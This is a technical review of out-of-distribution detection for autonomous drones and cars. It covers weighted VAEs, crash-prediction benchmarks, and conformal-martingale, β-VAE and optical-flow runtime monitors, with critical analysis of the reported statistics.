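Kulkarni and colleagues solved much of this problem by giving errors on labelled thin obstacles more weight in training. Each pixel of an obstacle that covers p pixels gets a weight of 6,000/p, but never less than 15, while background pixels get a weight of 1. Each pixel of a 100-pixel rod therefore counts 60 times as much as a pixel of the wall behind it. The error on thin obstacles fell to 22.1 in simulated images and from 69.2 to 28.4 in real ones. The error over the whole image rose from 277 to 405 in simulated images and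 from 350 to 420 in real ones, but this matters less for avoiding collisions. Obstacles of 40 pixels or fewer get no extra weight because they could be sensor noise. The method also needs labelled obstacles, so it doesn't directly address objects that are missing from the training data.

In simulated courses of 150 metres, with 20 flights per method, the drone with the weighted VAE avoided all collisions in 95 percent of flights among sparse obstacles, 80 percent at medium density and 60 percent at high density. ORACLE without a VAE achieved 95, 75 and 45 percent. The largest difference, at high density, was 12 successful flights compared with 9, which could be due to chance. Encoding and prediction together took 40 milliseconds on the drone's computer.

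The VAE can also learn to output something other than the original image. In *Task-driven Compression for Collision Encoding based on Depth Images*, Kulkarni and Alexis (2023) trained the decoder to produce a "collision image", in which each pixel gives the distance that a robot of a certain size can fly in that direction before it hits something. To make the training images, they placed a virtual cube the size of the robot at points along the edges of each obstacle. This makes a thin branch at least as wide as the robot, so it covers many more pixels and leaving it out adds more to the VAE's reconstruction error.

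This moves the target Y of the information bottleneck closer to the collision outcome. On the collision images, the error was 784 with 32 latent variables and 403 with 256. When Kulkarni and Alexis derived collision images from the reconstructions of an ordinary VAE, the errors were 4,829 and 2,540, more than six times as high. They didn't test the encoding in flight. The encoder is also more likely to represent an unfamiliar object correctly here than in a colour image, because the rule for enlarging obstacles depends on shape and distance, not on what the object is. It still has to apply that rule correctly to shapes it hasn't trained on.

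Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*, used the weighted VAE on a drone in Finnish forests. Three separately trained predictors take the 128 latent variables as input and forecast the collision risk of 256 candidate movements. The drone averages the three forecasts, which can hide disagreement between them.

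They found that the predictors sometimes proposed unsafe movements, especially in unfamiliar or very cluttered places, so they added a check that bypasses the VAE. It divides the depth image into sectors and blocks those in which too many pixels are closer than a minimum distance. It then blocks neighbouring sectors to allow for the drone's size. The check uses the depth measurements, after a filter has filled in some missing pixels, so an obstacle that the encoder has erased can still trigger it.

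In a dense spruce forest, the drone completed all 15 flights of 60 metres at a target speed of 1 metre per second. The original system with the weighted VAE completed 5 of 15, and a version retrained on synthetic forest data completed 8. Del Col and colleagues also changed the position tracking, the steering and the speed of the computation, so it is unclear how much the check contributed. In the hardest forest, the drone completed 12 of 15 flights. Some thin branches there were missing from the depth images, which made the forecasts too optimistic. Neither the VAE nor the separate check can account for a branch that the camera hasn't measured.

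## What the robot-car experiments found

McAllister and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car among walls and floors with new textures, a simulated car among unfamiliar traffic cones, and a real remote-control car in an unfamiliar building. Each time, they compared a collision predictor that receives the camera image directly with the same predictor when a VAE processes the image first. They used four predictors: a bootstrap ensemble, concrete dropout, Bayes by Backprop and a deterministic network, which has a single fixed set of weights. The VAE improved most of the results. But on the real car it helped the best predictor only slightly, and the benefit disappeared when the car drove itself 90 percent of the time.

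### Crashes averted and time spent autonomous

McAllister and colleagues measure both the share of crashes averted and the share of time the car drives itself, because a car that relied on constant help would avoid every crash without ever driving autonomously. Each value of the caution setting β gives a pair of these measurements, and the pairs form a curve. The better method averts more crashes at the same level of autonomy.

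A car that stops at randomly chosen moments 10 percent of the time averts about 10 percent of its crashes, and one that stops half of the time averts about half. A warning signal is useful only if it averts more crashes than random stopping does at the same stopping rate.

The curve resembles the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate (here, the share of crashes averted) against the false positive rate. A footnote in the paper equates the false positive rate with the share of time the car is not autonomous, but the footnote's formula, FP/(FP + TP), gives the false discovery rate, which is the share of alarms that are false. These are three different quantities. Suppose 100 of 1,000 moments lead to a crash, and the car asks for help at 80 of those and at 120 others. It is then not autonomous for 200 of the 1,000 moments, or 20 percent of the time. The false positive rate, the share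 of harmless moments that set off an alarm, is 120/900, or 13 percent. The false discovery rate is 120/200, or 60 percent. The formula is probably a slip, since the text and tables refer to time spent autonomous.

It is less clear whether the tables use the share of all time or the standard false positive rate. In the building where the real car trained, one method averted 93 percent of crashes at 90 percent autonomy. If that means the car stopped at 10 percent of all moments, and each moment counts once, at most 11 percent of moments can have preceded a crash. When the earlier car of Kahn and colleagues steered at random at 1.2 metres per second, it crashed after an average of 3.4 metres, or just under three seconds. At that rate, far more than 11 percent of moments would fall within two seconds of a crash. Either the newer recordings contain far fewer crashes, or the tables use the false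 positive rate. The paper gives no crash counts to settle this, but the random benchmark is the same in both cases.

The results come from recorded drives, so requests for help never changed what the car did. McAllister and colleagues worked out afterwards when each method would have asked for help and assumed that a human would have prevented the crash every time. Using recorded drives makes the comparison fair, because every method receives the same images and steering commands, but it also makes the task easier than real driving. In the simulations, a random controller chose the commands. If the predictor wrongly rates one of 100 plans as the safest, a random controller picks that plan about 1 percent of the time, but a planner that minimizes predicted risk picks it every time.

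### New textures in simulation

For the first test, the simulated car collected training data in three environments and test data in a fourth. All four had the same layout but different wall and floor textures. The car collected 30,000 motions in each environment, each consisting of one camera image and the sixteen steering commands that followed it. It could steer up to 30 degrees to either side.

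All four predictors averted more crashes with the VAE than without it at the same level of autonomy. Even the deterministic network, which has no weight uncertainty, improved. An alarm based only on the VAE's NLL did far worse than every other method. McAllister and colleagues present these results only as curves, so the improvement is hard to quantify precisely.

This test suits the method particularly well because only the textures change, so the same latent variables can plausibly describe familiar and unfamiliar scenes, as the method assumes. The three training environments also had the same layout with different textures, so the networks could learn that texture doesn't affect collisions. The real car trained in a single building and had much less variety of this kind.

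### Traffic cones that the car had never encountered

In the second test, the simulated car trained among a fixed set of objects and then drove through an environment that also contained orange and white traffic cones, so the unfamiliar part of the image was itself a hazard.

The VAE again improved on each predictor, but McAllister and colleagues claim this only for the part of the curve where the car drives mostly by itself, which they consider the most relevant. In their plots of one drive through each environment, the uncertainty stayed low in the training environment and rose when a cone came into view.

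Either the decoded images led to different forecasts, or the sets of weights gave different forecasts for the same image. The plot shows only the total uncertainty, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

The curves also count every crash, not only those into cones, so a method could score well by avoiding walls and familiar objects while still hitting some cones. The team recorded another environment, with only familiar objects in new positions, which could have helped isolate the effect of the cones, but the paper presents no curves for it.

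### A real car in another building

The real car's training data contain 53,018 motions from one building, and its test data contain 29,138 motions from another. The buildings differ in hallway width, floors, walls and ceilings. Some floors are carpeted and others are reflective. The table shows the percentage of crashes averted in the test building at each level of autonomy, with random stopping for comparison.

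| Method | 50% autonomous | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap ensemble | 89.6 | 86.2 | 81.7 | 75.3 | 65.2 |
| Bootstrap ensemble + VAE | 91.4 | 87.8 | 83.0 | 76.6 | 64.0 |
| Deterministic | 85.3 | 80.0 | 73.9 | 64.9 | 50.7 |
| Deterministic + VAE | 87.5 | 81.8 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 50.8 |
| Deterministic + NLL | 81.3 | 73.3 | 62.0 | 35.5 | 7.6 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 83.2 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 56.3 |
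| Bayes by Backprop + VAE | 89.1 | 85.3 | 79.5 | 70.9 | 56.1 |
| Concrete dropout | 82.0 | 78.5 | 74.9 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Concrete dropout + VAE | 88.9 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 70.9 | 56.6 |
| NLL alone | 23.6 | 18.2 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Random stopping | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The VAE improved 17 of the 20 results for the four predictors. All three exceptions were at 90 percent autonomy, where the fourth predictor gained only 0.1 points. At 50 percent autonomy, the gains ranged from 1.8 points for the bootstrap ensemble to 6.9 for concrete dropout. The ensemble missed 10.4 of every 100 crashes at that level without the VAE and 8.6 with it. At 90 percent autonomy, it missed 34.8 without the VAE and 36.0 with it.

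The VAE therefore helped most when a human was in control half of the time, which is of little use for a self-driving car. The intervention rule, μ − βσ < 2 seconds, may explain this. High autonomy requires a small β, so the spread σ, including the extra uncertainty from the VAE, has little influence on the decision. The predictor still receives decoded images, which may lack some detail.

The choice of predictor mattered more than the VAE. At every level of autonomy, the bootstrap ensemble without a VAE averted more crashes than any of the other three predictors did with a VAE. At 90 percent autonomy, replacing the deterministic network with an ensemble raised the share of crashes averted by 14.5 percentage points. This evidence favors the ensemble for an engineer who can add only one of the two.

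Differences of one or two points may be due to chance, and McAllister and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. If the test data contained 3,000 crashes, a result near 90 percent would have a standard error of about half a point. With 300 crashes, it would be 1.7 points, about as large as the ensemble's gain at 50 percent autonomy. Testing both versions of a predictor on the same crashes makes the estimated difference between them more precise, but retraining the networks could change that difference. The 17 improvements also aren't independent, because the five results in each row come from the same curve. The gains of 5.9 and 6.9 points are harder to attribute to chance.

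### How much of the loss the VAE recovered

The paper's appendix gives the same measurements for the building where the car trained. Comparing the two buildings gives an idea of how much each predictor lost in the move and how much of that loss the VAE recovered. At 50 percent autonomy, the percentages of crashes averted were:

| Predictor | Training building | Training building, with VAE | New building | New building, with VAE |
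|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap ensemble | 100.0 | 99.8 | 89.6 | 91.4 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 95.4 | 99.9 | 83.2 | 89.1 |
| Concrete dropout | 95.3 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 88.9 |
| Deterministic | 100.0 | 99.9 | 85.3 | 87.5 |

Without the VAE, the percentage of crashes the ensemble prevented was 10.4 points lower in the new building than in the old one. Adding the VAE recovered 1.8 of those points, or 17 percent of the loss. By the same calculation, it recovered 15 percent of the loss for the deterministic network, 48 percent for Bayes by Backprop and 52 percent for concrete dropout.

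The last two figures overstate how much the VAE helps with unfamiliar images. It also improved Bayes by Backprop by 4.5 points and concrete dropout by 4.7 in the training building, where the images were familiar, so most of the improvement in the new building may not come from translating unfamiliar images into familiar ones. With a VAE, the ensemble dropped 8.4 points from the training building to the new one, Bayes by Backprop 10.8, concrete dropout 11.1 and the deterministic network 12.4. These drops are only 1.4 to 2.3 points smaller than those without a VAE.

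The intervention rule may also explain the improvement on familiar images. Suppose the predictor wrongly predicts a collision in 4 seconds, and its different sets of weights all give nearly the same forecast, so σ is only 0.01 seconds. The car would request help only if β were above 200. Sampling different decoded images increases σ, so a lower β can trigger a request. The deterministic network without a VAE avoids this problem because its rule subtracts a fixed number of seconds from the forecast. This would explain why it did better than Bayes by Backprop and concrete dropout at 50 percent autonomy in both buildings. McAllister and colleagues did not test this explanation.

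At 90 percent autonomy, the four predictors' results fell by between 27.3 and 38.0 percentage points in the new building, and the VAE recovered almost none of that loss. In the training building, the VAE lowered the deterministic network's result from 88.7 to 86.0 percent, apparently because decoding the images removed some information that was useful to the network.

Part of the loss may be overfitting. McAllister and colleagues describe the results from the first building as performance on the training data, and networks usually do better on images they trained on than on new images of the same place. Separate test drives in the first building would show how much of the loss came from the change of building.

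### The NLL alarm did worse than random stopping

At 50 percent autonomy, the NLL alarm averted 23.6 percent of crashes in the new building, less than half as many as random stopping would. It was worse than random at every other level of autonomy too. In the training building, it averted only 18.3 percent at the same level, so the unfamiliar surroundings can't be the cause of its poor performance.

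Images with a high NLL therefore precede crashes less often than other images do. A car that instead asked for help when the NLL was low would avert about 76 percent of crashes at 50 percent autonomy in the new building, which is better than chance but worse than any of the four collision predictors.

A likely reason is that the NLL is low when a plain wall fills the image just before a crash. A long corridor with doors and furniture is harder to reconstruct, but it leaves the car more room to drive. The paper doesn't test this explanation. The NLL also doesn't depend on the steering plan.

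The NLL was also a poor detector of unfamiliar images. McAllister and colleagues found that histograms of the NLL for real training and test images overlapped considerably. Many images from the new building had an NLL that was normal for the old one, so no threshold could cleanly separate the two buildings. The alarm therefore often failed to identify the new building, and its ranking of the images was misleading about crashes.

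### Why adding the NLL made the deterministic rule worse

McAllister and colleagues also combined the NLL with the deterministic network's forecast. They tried all combinations of a threshold for the predicted time to collision and a threshold for the NLL, kept the best ones and applied them in the new building. They write the combined rule as

μ − β_μ − β_NLL < 2 seconds

This formula doesn't include the NLL of the image. As written, it subtracts two constants from the forecast, so it works the same way as the deterministic rule. But the two methods gave different results, so the car presumably asked for help when either the forecast or the NLL crossed its threshold.

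In the training building, the combination performed within 0.1 points of the deterministic rule. In the new building, it was 4.0 points worse at 50 percent autonomy and 43.1 points worse at 90 percent. The team must have chosen the thresholds on other data, most likely the training recordings. If they had chosen them for the new building, they could have avoided these losses by setting the NLL threshold high enough to switch the NLL alarm off.

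A threshold that rarely triggers an alarm in one building may trigger many in another. At 90 percent autonomy, the car can stop at only about 100 of every 1,000 moments. If images with a high NLL use up all 100 stops, none remain for the moments when the network predicts a crash. At this level, the combined rule averted 7.6 percent of crashes, the same as the NLL alone.

The other methods could have a similar problem in practice. The table compares them at equal autonomy in the new building, which is possible only after the drive, but an engineer has to choose β beforehand. The same β may produce many more requests for help in a new building than in the old one. The published results don't include how much autonomy the car would have had in the second building with a β chosen in the first.

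### Where the new images fall in latent space

To examine how the encoder handles unfamiliar images, McAllister and colleagues drew ten values of z for each image. They plotted these values on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together, without giving it the building each image came from. They then compared three groups: the images used to train the VAE, other familiar images and unfamiliar images.

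The two familiar groups had similar distributions, while the unfamiliar images were concentrated in areas that were rare in training. The VAE hadn't trained on the second familiar group either, so being new to the VAE isn't enough to put images in rare areas. The latent values therefore contain some information about whether an image is familiar, although the NLL separates the buildings poorly.

The unfamiliar images rarely fell in areas of the t-SNE plot with no training images. However, t-SNE distorts distances and densities when it reduces 32 dimensions to two, so points that overlap on the plot may be further apart in the original space.

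The paper also shows decoded versions of four images from the new building. The colour and shine of the floors often changed, while doors and objects stayed in place. The method needs this behaviour, but four examples are too few to establish how often the VAE removes an obstacle. A direct test would count the obstacles in many camera images and check how many remain in the decoded versions.

### Image size and later work

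The camera images are only 64 pixels wide. If the camera has a 90-degree field of view, each pixel spans about 5 centimetres at a distance of two metres, so a thin chair leg is narrower than a pixel. Larger images would show such obstacles more clearly, but the VAE would have to compress much more detail. The experiments don't establish whether the method would work as well with larger images.

Later papers cite the method, including *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (2022) and *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI* (2024). But there appears to be no independent replication and no later comparison on the same recordings, so the real-world evidence still comes from one car and one pair of buildings.

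## Runtime monitors for cyber-physical systems

McAllister and colleagues judge each camera image separately. Cai and Koutsoukos cite this method and Richter and Roy's autoencoder as examples of detection from single inputs, but their own monitor combines a series of scores before raising an alarm. They work on cyber-physical systems (CPS), where alarms must come early enough to change what a machine does, but not so often that the machine becomes useless.

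### Why testing before deployment isn't enough

Engineers usually judge a network by its error on test images kept out of training. Cai and Koutsoukos trained a network to estimate the distance to a stopped vehicle ahead, and its average error on test images was 0.56 metres. They used this figure to decide how much room the car should leave when it stops. When the simulated rain was heavier than in any training image, the error grew to almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped vehicle. The test images showed the same mild weather as the training images, so testing on them couldn't have revealed the problem.

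No training or test set covers everything a car will encounter, and Cai and Koutsoukos point out that these sets may under-represent the cases that matter most for safety. The error rate engineers measure beforehand may therefore not hold on the road, so researchers in cyber-physical systems treat uncertainty estimation as central to out-of-distribution detection. While the car drives, a detector estimates whether the measured error rate still applies.

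In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) make the same argument in terms of design. Engineers show that a system meets its requirements in an approximate environment made of simulations and recordings, but that doesn't imply that it meets them in the real environment.

A wrong distance estimate makes the car brake with the wrong force, which changes its position and every image that follows. This makes the error harder to undo than an ordinary classification error, such as a mislabeled photograph, which a program can correct later.

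A useful monitor needs few false alarms and a short delay, since a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers 28 metres during each second of delay. The monitor also has to finish calculating before the next image arrives, which Ramakrishna and colleagues put at 50 to 100 milliseconds for typical systems. They add that it should respond to every relevant kind of change, since a detector that catches heavy rain but misses glare could still have a good average score. Finally, the car needs a fallback, such as a human supervisor or a controller that uses radar instead of the camera. Some of these aims conflict. For example, a monitor that waits for more images before raising an alarm has fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

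### From an image to a p-value

Cai and Koutsoukos use conformal anomaly detection, which compares the score of each new image with the scores of familiar images. They train the detector on 8,160 images and collect another 2,040 under the same conditions as a calibration set. For each calibration image, they compute a nonconformity score α, a number that says how unlike the training data the image is. A new image with score α′ then gets a p-value, the share of the n calibration images that score at least as high:

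p = (number of calibration images with α ≥ α′) / n

If 20 of the 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is about 0.01. When the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, every rank is equally likely, so p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An alarm set at p < 0.01 therefore goes off for about 1 percent of such images, whichever score the engineers chose. For a single image, this alarm is equivalent to a threshold at the 99th percentile of held-out scores.

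This result holds if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Images drawn independently from the same distribution are exchangeable.

Cai and Koutsoukos propose two scores, the first of which is a VAE's squared reconstruction error. The detector samples N reconstructions of each camera image and scores each one, so one image yields N p-values.

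The second score comes from deep support vector data description (SVDD), which trains a network for anomaly detection directly. The network φ maps each image to a point, and training pulls the points of familiar images towards a fixed centre c. The score is the squared distance

α = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

The network could make this distance zero by mapping every image to c, including unfamiliar ones. To prevent this, its layers have no bias terms, which are constants that would let it produce the same output for every image. For the same reason, c is set to the average output for the training images before this stage of training starts. SVDD has no decoder and gives only one p-value per image.

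The p-value formula has a small flaw. It gives 0 when a new image scores higher than every calibration image, which makes the next step of the calculation infinite. A familiar image has a 1 in 2,041 chance of causing this, so at 20 independent images per second it would happen about once every 102 seconds. The usual formula, which appears in *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, adds 1 to the count and to n, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,041, or about 0.0005.

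### Accumulating small p-values

A single small p-value is weak evidence, because one familiar image in a hundred has a p-value below 0.01. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine several in a martingale, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. The power martingale multiplies one factor for each p-value:

M = ∏ ε p_i^(ε − 1)

Here ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, each factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies M by 5, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. The factor is 1 at p = 0.25, so M grows only when p-values tend to be smaller than that. Ten p-values of 0.01 raise M from 1 to about 9.8 million, while ten of 0.5 reduce it to 0.03.

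When the images are familiar, the p-values are evenly spread and the factor averages 1, so the game is fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 unit and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. If the p-values are independent, an alarm set at M = 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever going off on an endless series of familiar images. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes this standard test, which keeps updating one martingale and issues an alert when it reaches a threshold.

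Cai and Koutsoukos depart from the standard test in several ways. They average the power martingale over all values of ε, so that nobody has to choose one. The VAE detector also starts a new martingale for every camera image, from that image's N p-values, and adds up the results over time with a cumulative sum:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log M_(t−1) − δ)

Subtracting the constant δ at each step lowers the sum S towards zero while the images are familiar, and an alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold τ. One of their settings is δ = 10 and τ = 106. If log M stays at 30, S rises from zero by 20 with every image and exceeds the threshold on the sixth. S stays at zero if log M stays at 8, because 8 is less than δ.

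The SVDD detector computes its martingale M from the p-values of the last N camera images. It directly compares log M with a threshold, since the window already smooths out brief disturbances.

### Emergency braking in the rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car approaches a stopped vehicle from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour. The distance network processes 20 images per second, and a second network controls the brakes so that the car stops 1 to 3 metres short of the vehicle. In one ordinary run, the car stopped after 7 seconds, 1.98 metres from the vehicle.

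The simulator's rain level runs from 0 to 100 and changes only the images, not tyre grip. Training used levels up to 20. In 92 of 200 test runs, the rain gradually rose above 20, and in the other 108 it stayed within the training range. For each N, the table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms or, where two tied, the one with the shorter delay.

| Detector | N | False alarms | Missed runs | Mean delay (images) | Time per image |
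|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 19.8 | 18.7 ms |
| VAE | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.7 | 37.4 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18.5 | 75.2 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 20.9 | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 17.8 | 2.2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 13.3 | 2.2 ms |

A delay of 18 images is 0.9 seconds, during which the car travels up to 25 metres. But the delay starts when the rain setting passes 20, at which point the images barely differ from the training data. The setting rises by only 2 to 9 more points over the next 18 images. A sudden change would probably trigger an alarm sooner.

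Cai and Koutsoukos state that all the run times are much shorter than the time between images. This is wrong for the VAE with 20 samples, which takes 75 milliseconds when images arrive every 50. With 10 samples the VAE keeps up on a desktop computer with a graphics card, but it takes nearly ten times as long as the distance network it monitors (3.9 milliseconds). SVDD is faster than the distance network and at least as accurate as the VAE in this test, so the results give little reason to prefer the VAE.

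The false-alarm counts also cover very little driving, about 13 minutes in total if each of the 108 runs lasted about 7 seconds. Having no false alarms in 13 minutes is compatible with a true rate of about one every four minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average delay below 25 images, and they don't mention separate runs for this search. If they used the same 200 runs, new runs would probably give somewhat worse results.

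In one ordinary run, a speed limit sign came into view, the VAE reconstructed it poorly, and the p-values fell until the car had passed it. Such a drop could cause a false alarm. The sign had less effect on the SVDD detector, which averages over its window.

### Painted lines on the road

In the second test, CARLA's own driving network steered, accelerated and braked directly from camera images. Attackers can paint black lines on the road to make such a network divert the car. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the detectors on 506 images of unpainted roads and calibrated them on 127 more. The detectors flagged all 105 attacks staged at a right-hand corner.

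Only 69 of the 105 attacks caused a crash, so about a third of the alarms were for painted lines that didn't cause one. Cai and Koutsoukos leave distinguishing harmful lines from harmless ones to future research. The test also includes no results for drives without painted lines. A detector that raised an alarm for every image would also have flagged all 105 attacks, so the result doesn't show that the monitor is usable on an ordinary corner. Simulator studies that check whether alarms precede crashes test more directly whether an alarm indicates danger.

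### What the false-alarm guarantee covers

Cai and Koutsoukos describe their false-alarm rate as well calibrated. The theory supports this for a single p-value from an exchangeable image, but not for the alarm the car would act on, which also depends on δ, τ and how the detector combines p-values.

The guarantee on false alarms also doesn't limit how many dangers the monitor misses. If the nonconformity score were a random number unrelated to the image, the p-values would still be uniform, and an alarm at p < 0.01 would go off for 1 percent of familiar images and only 1 percent of images of a stepladder. Conformal methods inherit every weakness of the score. If a blank wall is easier to reconstruct than the calibration images, its p-value is close to 1, which multiplies the martingale by about 0.5 and makes an alarm less likely.

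Video frames are not exchangeable with the calibration images. Suppose an unusual but familiar road sign has a p-value of 0.05 and stays in view for one second, or 20 frames. With ε = 0.5, each frame multiplies the martingale by 2.24, so the 20 frames multiply it by 9.8 million. That would be overwhelming evidence of a change if the p-values were independent, but they all come from one sign, and one familiar scene in twenty has a p-value that low.

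Cai and Koutsoukos recognise that a martingale over a long drive would keep growing even on familiar roads, so the SVDD detector uses a short window. They argue that consecutive frames within the window differ mainly by noise, so one can treat them as exchangeable. However, this makes the frames exchangeable only with each other, not with the calibration images. Twenty consecutive frames may be nearly identical views of one sign, whereas 20 calibration images come from different moments of different drives. A shorter window limits how far the martingale can grow from one unusual scene, but doesn't make the p-values independent.

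Cai and Koutsoukos draw several samples from each frame with the VAE detector and present this as a way to obtain independent p-values. The samples are independent once the frame is fixed, but their errors depend mostly on the frame. If the VAE reconstructs a sign badly, it does so in every sample. Ten p-values of 0.05 multiply the martingale by 3,125. If the p-values were independent, the chance of reaching that value on a familiar frame would be at most 1 in 3,125, but if all ten samples share nearly the same p-value, it happens for about one familiar frame in twenty. Drawing more samples averages out the encoder's randomness without adding evidence about the frame.

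The settings in the braking test fit this explanation. Cai and Koutsoukos used δ = 5 with 5 samples and needed δ = 16 to 18 with 20 samples. If the p-values had been independent, log M would have tended to decrease for familiar images, and more samples would not have required a larger correction.

Even when images are independent, their conformal p-values are slightly dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few difficult images, every new image looks stranger than it should. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that this dependence invalidates Fisher's combination test, a standard way to merge p-values. Like Fisher's test, the power martingale depends only on the product of the p-values when their number is fixed. The effect is small with 2,040 calibration images and a window of 10 or 20, and larger with the 127 images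 of the painted-line test, but it is minor compared with the effect of correlation between frames.

The conformal calculation puts scores on a common scale, and the tuned thresholds determine how often the alarm goes off. Engineers still have to measure that rate on long drives in familiar places.

### Selected latent variables

Ramakrishna and colleagues score the latent variables of a β-VAE instead of the reconstruction. With a suitable β above 1, a change in a feature such as rain or brightness tends to affect only a few latent variables. They searched automatically for the β and number of latent variables that best separated these two features, and found β = 1.4 and 30 variables.

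To choose which of the 30 variables to monitor, they then measured how much each one's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior changed between consecutive images. They kept the five for which this measure varied most across scenes with different rain or brightness. The nonconformity score is the average divergence of these five, and the p-values, a martingale over 20 frames and a cumulative sum follow as before. One variable responds mainly to rain and another to brightness, so each gets its own alarm. These alarms show which feature changed, which may help the car choose a fallback.

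In CARLA, a car trained with rain and brightness settings up to 50 percent drove through scenes with up to 75 percent rain. The detector reached an F1 score of 97 percent. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of unfamiliar images that the detector catches. Versions that used all 30 or 40 variables scored between 69 and 90 percent, but they also used different values of β, so the choice of variables may not fully explain the difference.

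Ramakrishna and colleagues swapped the formulas for precision and recall. This doesn't affect the F1 score, which weights the two equally. But they also report a minimum sensitivity of 96 percent, based on recall. If they used the formula as written, the 96 percent is the share of alarms that were correct and doesn't show how many unfamiliar images the detector missed.

The detector took 74 milliseconds on one processor core, just within the 77 milliseconds between images. Using all 30 variables took about 400 milliseconds. The average delay was 12.6 images, or about one second. At 0.5 metres per second, the car covered only half a metre in that time, but a car at motorway speed would cover nearly 30 metres.

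When the alarm goes off in this system, CARLA's autopilot takes over the steering from the network. The autopilot uses road information built into the simulator instead of the camera, so it drives just as well in heavy rain. A real car has no fallback with perfect knowledge of its surroundings.

On a road that was not in the training data, the general alarm went off while the rain and brightness alarms stayed silent. This correctly indicated that something other than rain or brightness had changed, but not what it was or whether it mattered.

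The same question arises in a small test on real photographs from the nuImages dataset. Ramakrishna and colleagues trained the detector on streets with both pedestrians and traffic, and counted a scene as unfamiliar if either was missing. The detector flagged 65 of 70 unfamiliar images and missed the first five because its window takes time to respond. Most of the flagged images showed a street with almost no pedestrians, which is probably easier to drive through than a crowded one.

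### Comparing the image with the network's output

None of these detectors uses the driving network's prediction from the image. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (Cai, Li and Koutsoukos, 2020) builds the distance network into the VAE so that the monitor also uses its prediction. The VAE's prior, p(z | c), depends on the predicted distance c, so an image with a predicted distance of 5 metres should have a different z from one with 80 metres.

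This helps against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause a large error. Cai and colleagues altered the pixels slightly so that the network would predict a distance close to 100 metres, even when the stopped vehicle was near. The altered image then has the latent values of a distant vehicle, and the decoder draws one. The camera image still shows a near vehicle, so the reconstruction error is large, which reveals the attack even though the image looks practically unchanged.

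In one run of the braking test, the attack caused a distance error of almost 20 metres and a collision. Over 100 ordinary and 100 attacked runs, the monitor had no false alarms and missed no attacks under any of six settings. The average delay was between 1 and 9 images, or at most 0.45 seconds. The built-in distance network was slightly more accurate than the earlier separate one, with an average test error of 0.40 metres instead of 0.56. Using 20 samples again took too long, at 77 milliseconds per image.

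The attack was easier to detect than a determined attacker's would be. It didn't also try to deceive the monitor, and it changed pixels inside the computer, which can't be done by altering the road. Cai and colleagues didn't test the earlier VAE detector on the same attacks, so it is unclear how much the predicted distance contributed. The method suits collision prediction well because it tests whether an output is consistent with the image. But the predictor and the encoder share their first layers, so both could miss an unfamiliar obstacle that those layers ignore.

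### Motion between frames

In *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) argue that a monitor should respond to unusual movement around the car and ignore unfamiliar scenery. Their input is optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture has moved from one frame to the next. The flow changes greatly when a car swerves into the lane but hardly at all when a wall is repainted.

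Seven consecutive frames give six flow fields. One encoder compresses the horizontal movements into 12 latent variables, and another does the same for the vertical ones. The score is the sum of the divergences of all 24 variables from their priors.

Feng and colleagues compared this detector with their own implementations of Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE detector and the β-VAE detector. They used simulated drives from Synthia and real drives from nuScenes. The unfamiliar scenes included rain, crashes ahead, emergency braking and vehicles or pedestrians that suddenly appeared in the lane. On Synthia, the motion detector had AUROCs between 0.980 and 0.992. The other two reached at most 0.791 and 0.810, and both did worse than guessing on artificial rain. On real drives with artificial rain, however, Cai and Koutsoukos's detector did better, with an AUROC of 0.871 against the motion detector's 0.834.

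A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false alarms. With a threshold that catches 95 percent of the hazardous movements, more than half of the motion detector's alarms were false. Feng and colleagues then replaced the standard prior with one that matches the small spread of the flow values, and used a distance measure that suits it. This raised the share of correct alarms from 48 to 83 percent. These percentages depend on how common hazards are in the test. Hazards are far rarer on real roads, so a larger share of the alarms there would be false.

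The most interesting tests train detectors on one dataset and evaluate them on the other. The motion detector's AUROC fell by at most 0.026 when it was trained on real drives and tested on simulated ones, and by 0.053 to 0.064 in the reverse case. In six of eight such tests, the other two detectors had AUROCs around or below 0.5.

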